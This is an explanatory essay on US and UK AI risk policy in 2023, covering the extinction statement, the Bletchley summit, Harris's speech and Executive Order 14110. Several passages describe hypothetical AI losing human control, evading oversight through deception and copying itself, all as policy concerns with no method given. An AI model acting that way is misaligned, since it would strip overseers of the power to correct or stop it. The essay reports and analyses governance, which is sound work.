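# The US call to address the "full spectrum of AI risk" at the 2023 AI Safety Summit

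## The extinction warning of 2023 and the British summit

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the dangers of artificial intelligence, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments, AI companies, academics and civil society groups took part. On the opening day Kamala Harris, then Vice President of the United States, called for action on the "full spectrum of AI risk" in a speech at the US Embassy in London. She meant threats to humanity as well as threats to individuals, communities, institutions and vulnerable groups. Accounts often misdate the speech to the eve of the summit. Harris attended the summit in person on its second day. On 30 October, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies broad instructions on AI.

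Harris was responding to a warning from five months earlier, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives declared that the technology might cause human extinction. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had cited that declaration when he announced the summit. One can read Harris's phrase "full spectrum of AI risk" as agreeing with the warning, weakening it, or rebutting it.

### A statement of 22 words

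On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The extinction frame is this presentation of AI as a danger to human survival on a par with those two.

*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed the statement on the day of publication. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and three chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities and US Representative Ted Lieu also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*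 (2023) noted that Meta's leadership had not.

The May statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a long menu of proposed interventions "dilutes the message", and that a short text could unite experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies. This helps to explain who signed. In March another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few came from the leading laboratories. The May statement included no call to stop any work. Because it is so short, it also does not explain how AI would kill everyone or what governments should do about it.

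Sceptics replied that AI was too immature to threaten anyone's existence, and that biased and incorrect answers from current systems were the more pressing worry. But the center had also called it crucial, in its press release, to address the damage that people around the world already felt. The preamble to the statement mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks", which is very close to the phrase Harris used in November. The dispute was therefore mainly about which risks should come first.

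### What the risk terms mean

Four terms recur in the argument, and people often run them together.

An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) dates the concept to the early twenty-first century, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work. The political scientist Nathan Sears, whose abstracts appear in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, set the threshold for man-made existential threats at the collapse of civilization, with extinction as the upper limit. An example would be an AI system that seized the resources people need to live and that nobody could switch off.

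Catastrophic misuse means using AI to do damage on a very large scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, describes how a group without scientific training might build a known biological weapon with a model's help, and how specialists might use AI to create new biological agents.

In a loss of control, the AI system itself acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, describes two ways this could happen. Humans might hand over more and more control to systems with the wrong aims, or future systems might actively reduce human control. A company that let software run its operations and could no longer take them back would be an example of the first.

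Present harms are the damage AI already does, as when police arrest the wrong person because a face-recognition program has matched the wrong photograph.

The term "existential" describes how bad an outcome is, whereas "misuse" and "loss of control" describe how it comes about. A criminal who shuts down a hospital with an AI-written computer virus has misused AI but has not threatened humanity's survival. A government can therefore do a great deal about misuse without accepting that AI might cause extinction. Risks can also move from future to present. In 2023 officials mostly discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks as something to prepare for, but the experts in the 2026 study say AI is already being used to find software vulnerabilities and power disruptive malware.

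### How the warning became a summit

The idea of a British summit was older than the statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a House of Lords committee that in 2018 proposed a global meeting in London on the ethical use of AI. The committee thought the real risks were mundane, and nothing came of the proposal at the time. As late as March 2023, Sunak's government was promising a "pro-innovation" approach and thought it was too early for new rules on foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks).

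A meeting at Downing Street in May changed the subject. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and, according to Ritchie and colleagues, argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. The companies that the summit would discuss thus helped propose it. On 7 June the UK government announced the summit in *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, which cited the experts' warning of the week before.

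Sunak went to Washington that week to win American support, and succeeded. Biden (2023) said on 8 June, in *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, that the United States was looking to Britain to lead the effort that autumn. He remarked that the architects of AI were themselves worried about it getting out of hand, and that talk of machines thinking for themselves was close to science fiction. In the same answer, he asked for watermarks on everything that AI produces. Biden was already raising both remote and everyday concerns, without ranking them.

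The written commitment was more exact. In *Joint Statement—The Atlantic Declaration* (2023), which the Biden administration issued with Britain on the same day, the United States welcomed the summit, promised to attend "at a high level" and endorsed its focus on "safety and security at the frontier of this technology". The next sentence describes America's own work as "a comprehensive approach to AI-related risk and opportunities". The administration therefore knew in June that the agenda would be narrow, so surprise cannot explain Harris's insistence on breadth in November.

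Sunak made the case to the public on 26 October, at the Royal Society in London. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began with the risk that AI could help people build chemical or biological weapons, then turned to terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. He raised the possibility that humanity could lose control of AI completely only after these, limiting it to "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and quoted the May statement in full. He immediately added that nobody needed to lose sleep over this risk now and that some experts thought it would never materialize, but that leaders had to act because the consequences would be so serious if it did.

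Sunak planned to create an AI Safety Institute to test models, set up an international panel of experts to report on the science, and push at the summit for a first international statement on the risks, which became the Bletchley Declaration. He said the government would not rush to regulate. His speech also covered a spectrum of risks, since he described the institute's remit as ranging from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers.

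### What the summit covered and what it left out

The summit's official scope was narrower than the speech's. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants and the public, limited the event mainly to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with a few specialized systems that might have dangerous capabilities. It highlighted the risks of misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as the leading examples, and loss of control. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* included roundtables on both, and another on unpredictable leaps in model capabilities.

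The term "frontier" also drew criticism. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had objected in July that the term was a moving target, which left existing models out of governance.

The introduction left misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to other forums, but said this did not minimize them. National governments and international bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 (the group of seven large industrial democracies) were already working on such problems, and Britain wanted the summit to complement that work. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, gave the same explanation in ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023), saying that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid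 duplicating work elsewhere, for instance in the G7.

This is a sensible reason for dividing up the work, but weaker evidence that anyone was dealing with the other problems. The G7 published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, but companies were free to ignore it. At home, Britain was still considering these risks through its March policy paper, which favoured restraint throughout. The British introduction also refers to addressing "the full range of risks" across all these forums. The British and US governments could therefore both claim to care about every risk, but they differed over which ones belonged on the agenda at Bletchley Park and under the name of AI safety. That choice mattered because a summit of about 100 people, attended by prime ministers and the world's press, gives its subject an importance that a working group does not.

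### Securitization and the American answer

Securitization theory, from international relations, fits what the signatories, and then Sunak, were attempting. In securitization, a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience accepts this, and exceptional measures become legitimate. According to E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, the speaker needs enough standing to move the issue beyond ordinary politics. The thing under threat, or referent object, is often a state, though it can be an identity or an ecosystem. Securitization fails unless the audience agrees on the nature of the threat and supports extraordinary measures. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, for example, President François Hollande declared that France was at war, and border controls and a state of emergency followed. The theory concerns how people came to treat an issue as a threat,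 not whether the threat is real.

Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state, up to humanity as a whole. *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (Buzan and Waever, 2009) introduced the concept and recalled that earlier theory had concentrated on states because audiences for claims on behalf of the whole world are hard to find. There is no world government to persuade. Sears concluded from this that the great powers determine between them whether such claims succeed. Joint action becomes possible if they agree that humanity is in danger, but the attempt fails if each fears its rivals more than the common threat, as happened with the international control of atomic energy in the 1940s. Sears died in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, so the theory was not designed to fit it.

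In these terms, the researchers and executives were the first speakers, humanity was the referent object, and governments were the audience. Sunak was persuaded enough to become a speaker himself. The United States was the most important audience because most of the leading AI firms were there, as Gill observes in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*. Britain could test models and convene meetings, but it could not by itself bind those firms in the United States.

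How far the case meets the theory's own standard is debatable. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed 25 texts and speeches and classed the May statement as strong macrosecuritization, which asserts an existential threat and calls for more than conventional risk management. The statement clearly names a threat and a referent object, but it calls for no exceptional measures unless its comparison with nuclear war implies them. Sunak likewise raised the possibility of humans losing control of AI, then declined to legislate. Dragos Tudorache, who was steering the European Union's AI law through its parliament, told ITPro Today that it made no sense to see a substantial risk and do nothing about it. That understates Britain's response, which included a testing institute with £100 million behind it, but the institute was not an emergency measure.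 It would therefore be unreasonable to require emergency powers from Washington as proof that it took the warning seriously.

Accepting the 2023 extinction warning means treating the threat to humanity as real and acting on it. General statements about safe AI would not be enough. Evidence of acceptance would be rules, money or institutions directed at dangers on that scale.

Diluting the warning means still speaking of a threat to humanity but applying that language to so many harms that the threat loses its priority. A long list does not prove dilution, since a government with ample resources could address every harm on it, but resources are seldom ample. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assumes that governance resources and public attention are limited, making trade-offs unavoidable, and sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. Harm that is already occurring counts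 towards urgency. Present harms will therefore tend to rank high on urgency and extinction high on consequences, so a government can give extinction a lower priority without disputing the warning.

Contesting means disputing the definition of safety or the priority given to extinction. A government might argue that "safety" should cover discrimination as well as disaster, or that people whom AI is already hurting have a stronger claim to attention. This is a form of counterframing, which means responding to one way of presenting a problem with another, and a government can do it without denying that AI could cause extinction. The same government can also give more than one of the three answers. A vice president may dispute the priority in a speech while an agency tests whether models could help people make biological weapons.

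## What Washington said about AI risk before London

The dates mostly suggest that Harris's insistence on breadth continued what American officials were already saying, though it could also have been a reply to Britain, whose narrow agenda Washington had known about since June. The White House set out its concern with discrimination and privacy nearly eight months before the extinction statement. Harris put security, civil rights and democracy into a single sentence on 4 May 2023, more than three weeks before that statement and a month before Britain announced the summit. In her statements of May and July, she did not discuss which threats deserve the word "existential", as she later did in London.

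### The Blueprint and the NIST framework

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights on 4 October 2022. It has no legal force. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), in *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, presented it as a guide to designing and using automated systems in ways that protect the public's rights. The opening text, which also appears as OSTP's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), places the misuse of such systems "among the great challenges posed to democracy today". Its examples are patient-care systems that proved unsafe, ineffective or biased; hiring and credit algorithms that reproduce old inequities or add new ones; and unchecked collection of social media data. The Blueprint's five principles cover safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination,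 data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative.

The Blueprint covers risks to patients, job applicants and borrowers, but no threat to humanity. This omission shows where the administration started, and can hardly be a rebuttal of the later extinction warning, because the Blueprint appeared eight weeks before ChatGPT.

Ami Fields-Meyer, one of the three officials who signed the release post, later became a senior policy adviser to Vice President Harris. According to Axios' *Harris tech advisers to watch* (2024), he played a key role in AI policy in her office.

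The second document was broader, and it described something like a spectrum of risk ten months before Harris used her phrase. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organizations that build or use AI. NIST defined risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how bad its consequences would be, so a very unlikely event can still be a large risk if the damage would be great enough. People usually argue for taking extinction seriously in the same way. The framework says AI might harm individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet.

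NIST went further in a passage on priorities, advising organizations to safely stop building and using any system that presents an unacceptable level of risk until they have the danger under control. It gave three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm that is imminent, severe harm that is already occurring, and "catastrophic risks". NIST thus treated both present harms and catastrophic risks as grounds for stopping, two months before the open letter that asked laboratories to pause. Elsewhere it recommended that organizations be able to shut down or modify systems that deviate from their operators' intentions.

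This has limited significance. The framework was voluntary, and NIST expressly let each organization decide how much risk to tolerate, so a company that judged its model safe enough could comply and proceed. The passage also falls well short of saying that AI could end humanity. It does not define a catastrophic risk, and "the planet" appears next to "the environment", which suggests ecological damage.

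### How the White House answered the warnings of 2023

The administration first reacted publicly to talk of extinction on 30 March 2023, when Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether AI development meant that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*, reported that she laughed. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* noted that she also did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate the technology.

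The tone was more serious five weeks later, when Harris met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House on 4 May. In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) warned that AI could "dramatically increase threats to safety and security", infringe civil rights and privacy, and erode faith in democracy. She traced these concerns to her work as California's attorney general against scams on older people and the online harassment of women and girls, and to her part, as a senator, in investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. She told the companies that they had an ethical, moral and legal responsibility for the safety of their products, and said that she and Biden would advance potential new regulations and support legislation.

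The official account of the meeting, quoted in MeriTalk's *Leading AI Experts Warn on Risk of Extinction*, referred to "both the current and potential risks AI poses to individuals, society, and national security". *Vice President Harris and Senior Administration Officials Meet with Tech CEOs* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists three topics: transparency, the evaluation of systems for safety and effectiveness, and their security against malicious attack. Officials also told the companies, which had the most advanced models, to comply with the Blueprint, a document about patients and job applicants. Harris took this combination of security and protections for individuals to London.

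The extinction statement followed on 30 May, and a reporter asked Jean-Pierre that day whether Biden agreed with it. In the transcript by Rev (2023), she replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, that the country had to mitigate its risks before seizing its opportunities, and that companies had to make sure their products were safe before release. She did not say whether AI might cause extinction. Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* shows that Biden had posted nearly the same sentence about risks and opportunities on 4 May. Jean-Pierre also described the statement as a letter from Elon Musk and chief executives, apparently confusing it with the March letter, which Musk had signed.

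The next day another reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the council took the warning seriously (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Kirby said that there was both promise and peril, that Biden wanted government and industry to work together on both, and finally that "we're taking this extremely seriously". He had just been speaking about AI's promise and challenges in general, so "this" does not necessarily refer to extinction. Unlike Jean-Pierre in March, however, he did not dismiss the warning.

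Both answers were general statements about risk, although the questions were about extinction. They don't establish a considered position, since spokespeople often answer hard questions with a prepared line. But the prepared line covered risks of every kind, and it predated the extinction statement.

### The meeting of 12 July and the "false choice"

On 12 July Harris invited ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups to her ceremonial office. None of the ten led an organization devoted mainly to catastrophic risk. They included Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions; Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Jo Ann Jenkins of AARP, which represents older Americans; Mary Anne Franks of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative; and Sneha Revanur of the youth group Encode Justice. The other five led UnidosUS, Upturn, the National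 Fair Housing Alliance, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund.

According to the White House account, the guests gave examples of people AI was already harming: older people targeted by AI-enabled scams, women denied job interviews by a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skip breaks and risk their health because automated trackers monitor them. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* adds deepfakes, automated decisions about public benefits, job loss and deskilling, and police use of AI. One participant said officials gave no immediate response on policing. Harris spoke for about eight minutes. *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023* (Gaynor, 2023) notes her concern about racial bias, misinformation, what AI systems learn, and how people use the data.

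The official wording changed slightly between May and July. The July account again refers to "current and potential risks", but only to individuals and society, without May's reference to national security. The most likely explanation is that the guests were different. Harris's office emphasized different risks to different audiences, so differences between the London speech and what American officials said elsewhere may also reflect who was listening.

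Harris told the group that it was a "false choice" to pit advancing AI against protecting the public. She said governments should neither slow innovation that improves lives nor trample on people's rights. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, used the same phrase. Her reason, published in the center's *CDT CEO Joins Vice President Harris Roundtable on AI* (2023), was that a system that discriminates or does not work harms the business or agency relying on it as well as the person it affects. An employer, for example, loses out when its software rejects good candidates.

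This argument about innovation and protection is separate from the claim that governments can deal with present harms and catastrophic risks at the same time. Protective rules might improve products even if there were too few officials to cover both discrimination and biological weapons. Givens made the two points separately. Before discussing the false choice, she warned that attention to generative AI and the long-term risks of highly capable models might distract from harms already under way, and she asked the administration to keep working on those harms "even as you address other AI issues too".

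The best argument that present and future dangers need not compete comes from an essay in Time, which traced both to the same causes. According to the essay, the Dutch tax administration replaced human judgment with AI for efficiency, and the same pressure, together with competition and weak accountability, would push organizations to hand more work to more capable systems with too little testing. If that is right, stronger accountability helps against both dangers. This seems convincing for general remedies such as testing before release, but less so for specialist work, since the people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a virus are not the people who enforce fair housing law. Harris did not make this argument in July. The phrase "current and potential risks" was a claim that the government would handle both, with no explanation of how it would divide its effort.

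### The voluntary commitments

Nine days later, on 21 July, Biden announced that seven companies had made voluntary safety commitments. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names their representatives, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to let insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks, protect the unreleased numerical weights that make up a trained model, and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

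The commitments are the clearest evidence that the administration was also working on large-scale dangers before London. The testing was to include red-teaming, in which testers look for flaws by trying to make a system fail or do harm. The companies agreed to give particular attention to whether a model could help people develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, control physical systems, or make copies of itself. The list also included bias and discrimination. Weapons and hacking are cases of catastrophic misuse, and a model that copies itself is a step towards loss of control. The document does not mention extinction, but the administration would have had little reason to ask companies to look for such dangers if it thought they were imaginary.

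The promises carried no penalties, and critics objected to this at the time. Harris later called them an initial step. Her role in obtaining them is less clear. FedScoop's *Harris likely to combine Biden AI policies with Silicon Valley-informed approach* cites two unnamed people with knowledge of White House operations who said that her office had led the effort, and Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, credited her with the idea. But the article appeared in July 2024, when she was about to become the Democratic presidential nominee and her allies had strong reason to give her credit. In the same article, Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, said that her role leading AI policy had been inconsistent and probably owed more to her existing relationships in Silicon Valley. If the accounts crediting her are right, Harris, the official best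 known for stressing AI's present harms, also pressed for the agreement that went furthest on catastrophic ones.

### "Existential to whom?" and the pressure from both sides

Aides later said that Harris often asked "existential to whom?" when colleagues discussed the dangers of AI. The question does not appear in any known dated record from before the London speech. The aides' recollection may be accurate, but it is weak evidence of what she thought in the spring and summer of 2023, because a famous speech tends to shape how people remember a politician's earlier remarks.

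The idea behind the question was certainly in circulation. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* put it most sharply, saying that wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography were the real threat and that the idea of AI wiping out humanity was imaginary. That goes well beyond what Givens told Harris in July and anything in Harris's own statements. Harris had good opportunities to hear the milder version. Besides the July meeting, the White House held a listening session with union leaders that month, and Givens told CyberScoop that consumer protection was clearly very important to the vice president. After London, a coalition of technology safety, labor and competition advocates wrote to thank Harris for stressing harms that affect people now, according to *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit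 kicks off* (2024), published by The Tech Oversight Project, which led the coalition.

Pressure from the other side came through the companies, whose leaders had signed the extinction statement, and through philanthropy. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon paid for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this network drew lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from harms such as discrimination, and that licensing rules for advanced models could protect the leading companies from competitors. The organizations denied steering policy this way.

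The reporting established who paid the fellows, which is a legitimate public concern. Showing that the money changed a policy would require evidence that officials would otherwise have decided differently. The danger from biological weapons can be real even if a funder has an interest in the subject, just as workplace surveillance can be real even if a union has an interest in jobs. The story also dealt mainly with Congress and the agencies rather than with Harris's office. The administration had been speaking of security and civil rights together since at least 4 May, five months before Politico described the network.

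## Executive Order 14110 and its mix of risks

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 1 November, the day Harris spoke in London. An executive order is a president's instruction to the agencies he controls. It can bind private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives him that power, and much of the argument over this order was about whether any statute did.

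The order runs to just under 20,000 words, making it the third longest in American history, according to *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024). The two longer orders set out and later updated the manual for courts martial. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was testifying against the order before a House subcommittee.

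Biden's order addressed both catastrophic misuse and present harms, much as Harris's speech did. It legally required companies building the largest models to report to the government. Most of its provisions on discrimination, work, health and privacy instead directed agencies to study problems or write guidance, and its strictest rules on present harms applied to the government's own use of AI.

### Eight principles and four missing words

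Section 1 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) begins with AI's "promise and peril", much as John Kirby had in May when a reporter asked about the extinction statement. It then lists the harms that irresponsible use could cause: worse bias, discrimination, fraud and disinformation; workers with less power or no job; weaker competition between firms; and, last, risks to national security. The list includes no global risks, such as extinction.

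Section 2 gives agencies eight principles. AI must be safe and secure. Policy should promote innovation and competition, support workers, advance equity and civil rights, protect consumers, and protect privacy and civil liberties. The government should manage the risks of its own AI, and the United States should lead internationally. The first principle covers the large dangers, as security risks involving "biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and other national security dangers". The fourth, on equity and civil rights, has the most forceful language. In it, Biden promised that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" the use of AI against people who already lack equal opportunity and justice.

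The words "existential", "extinction", "catastrophic" and "humanity" do not occur in the order. NIST had used "catastrophic risks" in its framework that January, so the drafters had a federal precedent for that term. They may have avoided such words for legal reasons, since the president was relying on a defense statute and therefore had good reason to write about national security. Nobody can cite the order as official agreement that AI might end human life. In the terms of securitization theory, its referent object (the thing to be protected) is the United States.

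The words missing from the order are weaker evidence of what the administration feared than its definitions and reporting duties, which are much more specific about dangerous models than its opening sections. An official who worried about human extinction and one who worried only about terrorism could both have wanted the same tests for biological weapons.

### What makes a model "dual-use"

The order's central definition, in section 3(k), is of a dual-use foundation model. Such a model must be trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which it learns by predicting parts of the data without people labelling the answers. It must have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national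 economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities in many kinds of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

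The weapons and cyber examples are cases of catastrophic misuse. The third example is more surprising in a presidential order from 2023, because it seems to describe a loss of control. The wording does not specify who evades control, so it could also cover a criminal who uses a model to hide from investigators. But "human control or oversight" more naturally means control over the AI system, and a model that deceives its operators to escape their supervision was one of the main things the signatories of the extinction statement feared. The order thus covers one way AI could cause extinction, although it does not mention extinction.

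A model still meets the definition if safeguards block its dangerous capabilities, as when a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but the underlying model could explain it. This makes sense because people can remove safeguards, especially when a developer has published the model's weights. Section 4.6 did not restrict the publication of weights, but it required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report to the president within 270 days on the risks and benefits of models with published weights, and on possible rules for them.

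### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 contains the order's direct duties for AI companies, which it required the Secretary of Commerce to impose within 90 days. It cited the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defense. The stated aim was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI".

A company developing a potential dual-use foundation model, or showing an intent to develop one, had to keep the government informed about its training activities and plans, including how it protected training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it secured them, the results of relevant red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

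Until NIST wrote the guidance for these tests, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on whether a model could make it easier for people outside governments to develop, acquire and use biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, or replicate or spread itself. These subjects closely follow the voluntary commitments of July, but the order required any company above the thresholds to give its findings to the government.

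The order addresses loss of control most concretely in its request about self-replication. A model that can copy itself to other computers is harder to switch off, because shutting down one machine no longer stops it. The interim list omits bias, which had also appeared among the July commitments, although the order defines red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". The mandatory part of the order therefore focused companies on the large dangers.

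These duties had clear limits. During the interim period, a company owed the results of "any" testing it had conducted, so one that had run no tests had no results to send. Twenty state attorneys general, in a letter that Chilson quotes, read section 4.2 as requiring companies to conduct tests as well as report them, but the text gives that reading less support than they suggest, at least for that period. Section 4.2 also gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release. If a company reported that its model could replicate itself, the government would need some other authority to act.

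Two further reporting rules concerned computing power. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total capacity. Commerce was also to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The cloud rules rested on different law, and in the White House's *House Document 118-75*, a message to Congress, Biden presented them as additional steps under the national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015.

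### The thresholds, worked through

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model finishes training, because nobody can be sure what the model will be able to do. The order therefore used computing power as an interim test. It directed the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until Commerce set them, the order's own thresholds applied, measured in integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

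A general model had to be reported if its training used more than 10^26 operations in total. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A computing cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center, were connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

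A cluster exactly at the limit of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations for a general model. It would take longer in practice, because chips wait for data from one another and sometimes fail. At 40 per cent of its maximum speed, for instance, the cluster would need about 29 days. At full speed, it would reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, or less than 17 minutes.

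*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, cites a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. At that speed, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second would need roughly 50,000 chips. Only a very rich organization could own such a cluster, so the rule did not affect ordinary businesses or university laboratories.

The model threshold was also high for its time. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), the threshold exceeded the computing power used to train most models then in use, and researchers had estimated that no model had yet reached it, with OpenAI's GPT-4 just below. The rule was aimed at the next generation of models, like the British idea of the frontier. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger.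 The rule could miss a smaller model that helps with a cyberattack and require reports on a very large one that is harmless. Still, officials can measure computation before a model exists, when they cannot yet measure its abilities.

### Biological weapons and infrastructure

The order assigned most of the other large dangers to agencies. The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether AI could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. Homeland Security had 180 days to assess how people might misuse AI for such weapons and to recommend ways of regulating models. The Defense Department was to commission a study of biological risks from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

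The order went furthest on synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, which laboratories can order by post and an attacker could use to build a pathogen. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for suppliers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require their grant recipients to buy only from suppliers that followed it. The framework was voluntary for suppliers, but a company that ignored it would lose federally funded customers. This was one of the few parts of the order meant to change what people outside government did, and it used grant money instead of a new prohibition.

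The order might also have led to binding rules for critical infrastructure. It told regulators to assess how AI could make power grids, banks and other essential services more vulnerable, and told Homeland Security to build NIST's framework into its safety guidelines. Within a further 240 days, senior officials had to take steps towards making suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory, though agencies would still have needed legal authority for each rule.

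### Workers, patients and equal treatment

Several sections of the order address present harms. Biden told the Attorney General to coordinate enforcement of existing anti-discrimination law and to bring together the heads of the federal civil rights offices within 90 days. The Labor Department had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to explain how fair housing and credit laws applied to tenant screening and to advertising that used algorithms.

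The order required the Labor Department to publish principles for employers on job losses, health and safety, pay, and the data they collect about staff. The department also had to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor workers must still pay them for all the hours they work. This partly addressed the complaint about warehouse trackers that Harris had heard in July, but it restated a requirement of the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 and gave workers no new right to refuse monitoring. The order also called for two reports, one on AI's effect on the labor market and one on the government's ability to help people who lost their jobs.

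The Department of Health and Human Services had to create a task force within 90 days, which then had a year to produce a strategic plan for AI in health care. The plan would cover human oversight, monitoring after a product enters use, and checks for discrimination. The department also had a year to set up an "AI safety program" with organizations that collect information on medical errors, to identify and track clinical errors caused by AI, including harm "through bias or discrimination". The order, issued two days before Harris's speech, already used safety in her broad sense, since it treated a biased diagnosis as a safety problem.

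On privacy, the order directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, to identify the personal data that agencies buy from data brokers and consider better safeguards. It gave NIST a year to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a technique that lets people share information about a group while provably limiting what anyone can learn about one member. The government would also fund research on such techniques, but companies that collect or sell data got no new duties.

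Section 4 of the order, on safety and security, covers synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that algorithms have made or significantly altered. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways to label and detect such content, trace its origin, and stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It then had 180 days to issue guidance, and OMB would later tell agencies how to label and authenticate official content. Biden had asked in June for watermarks on everything that AI produced, but the order did not require private companies to add them.

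### Rules for the government's own use

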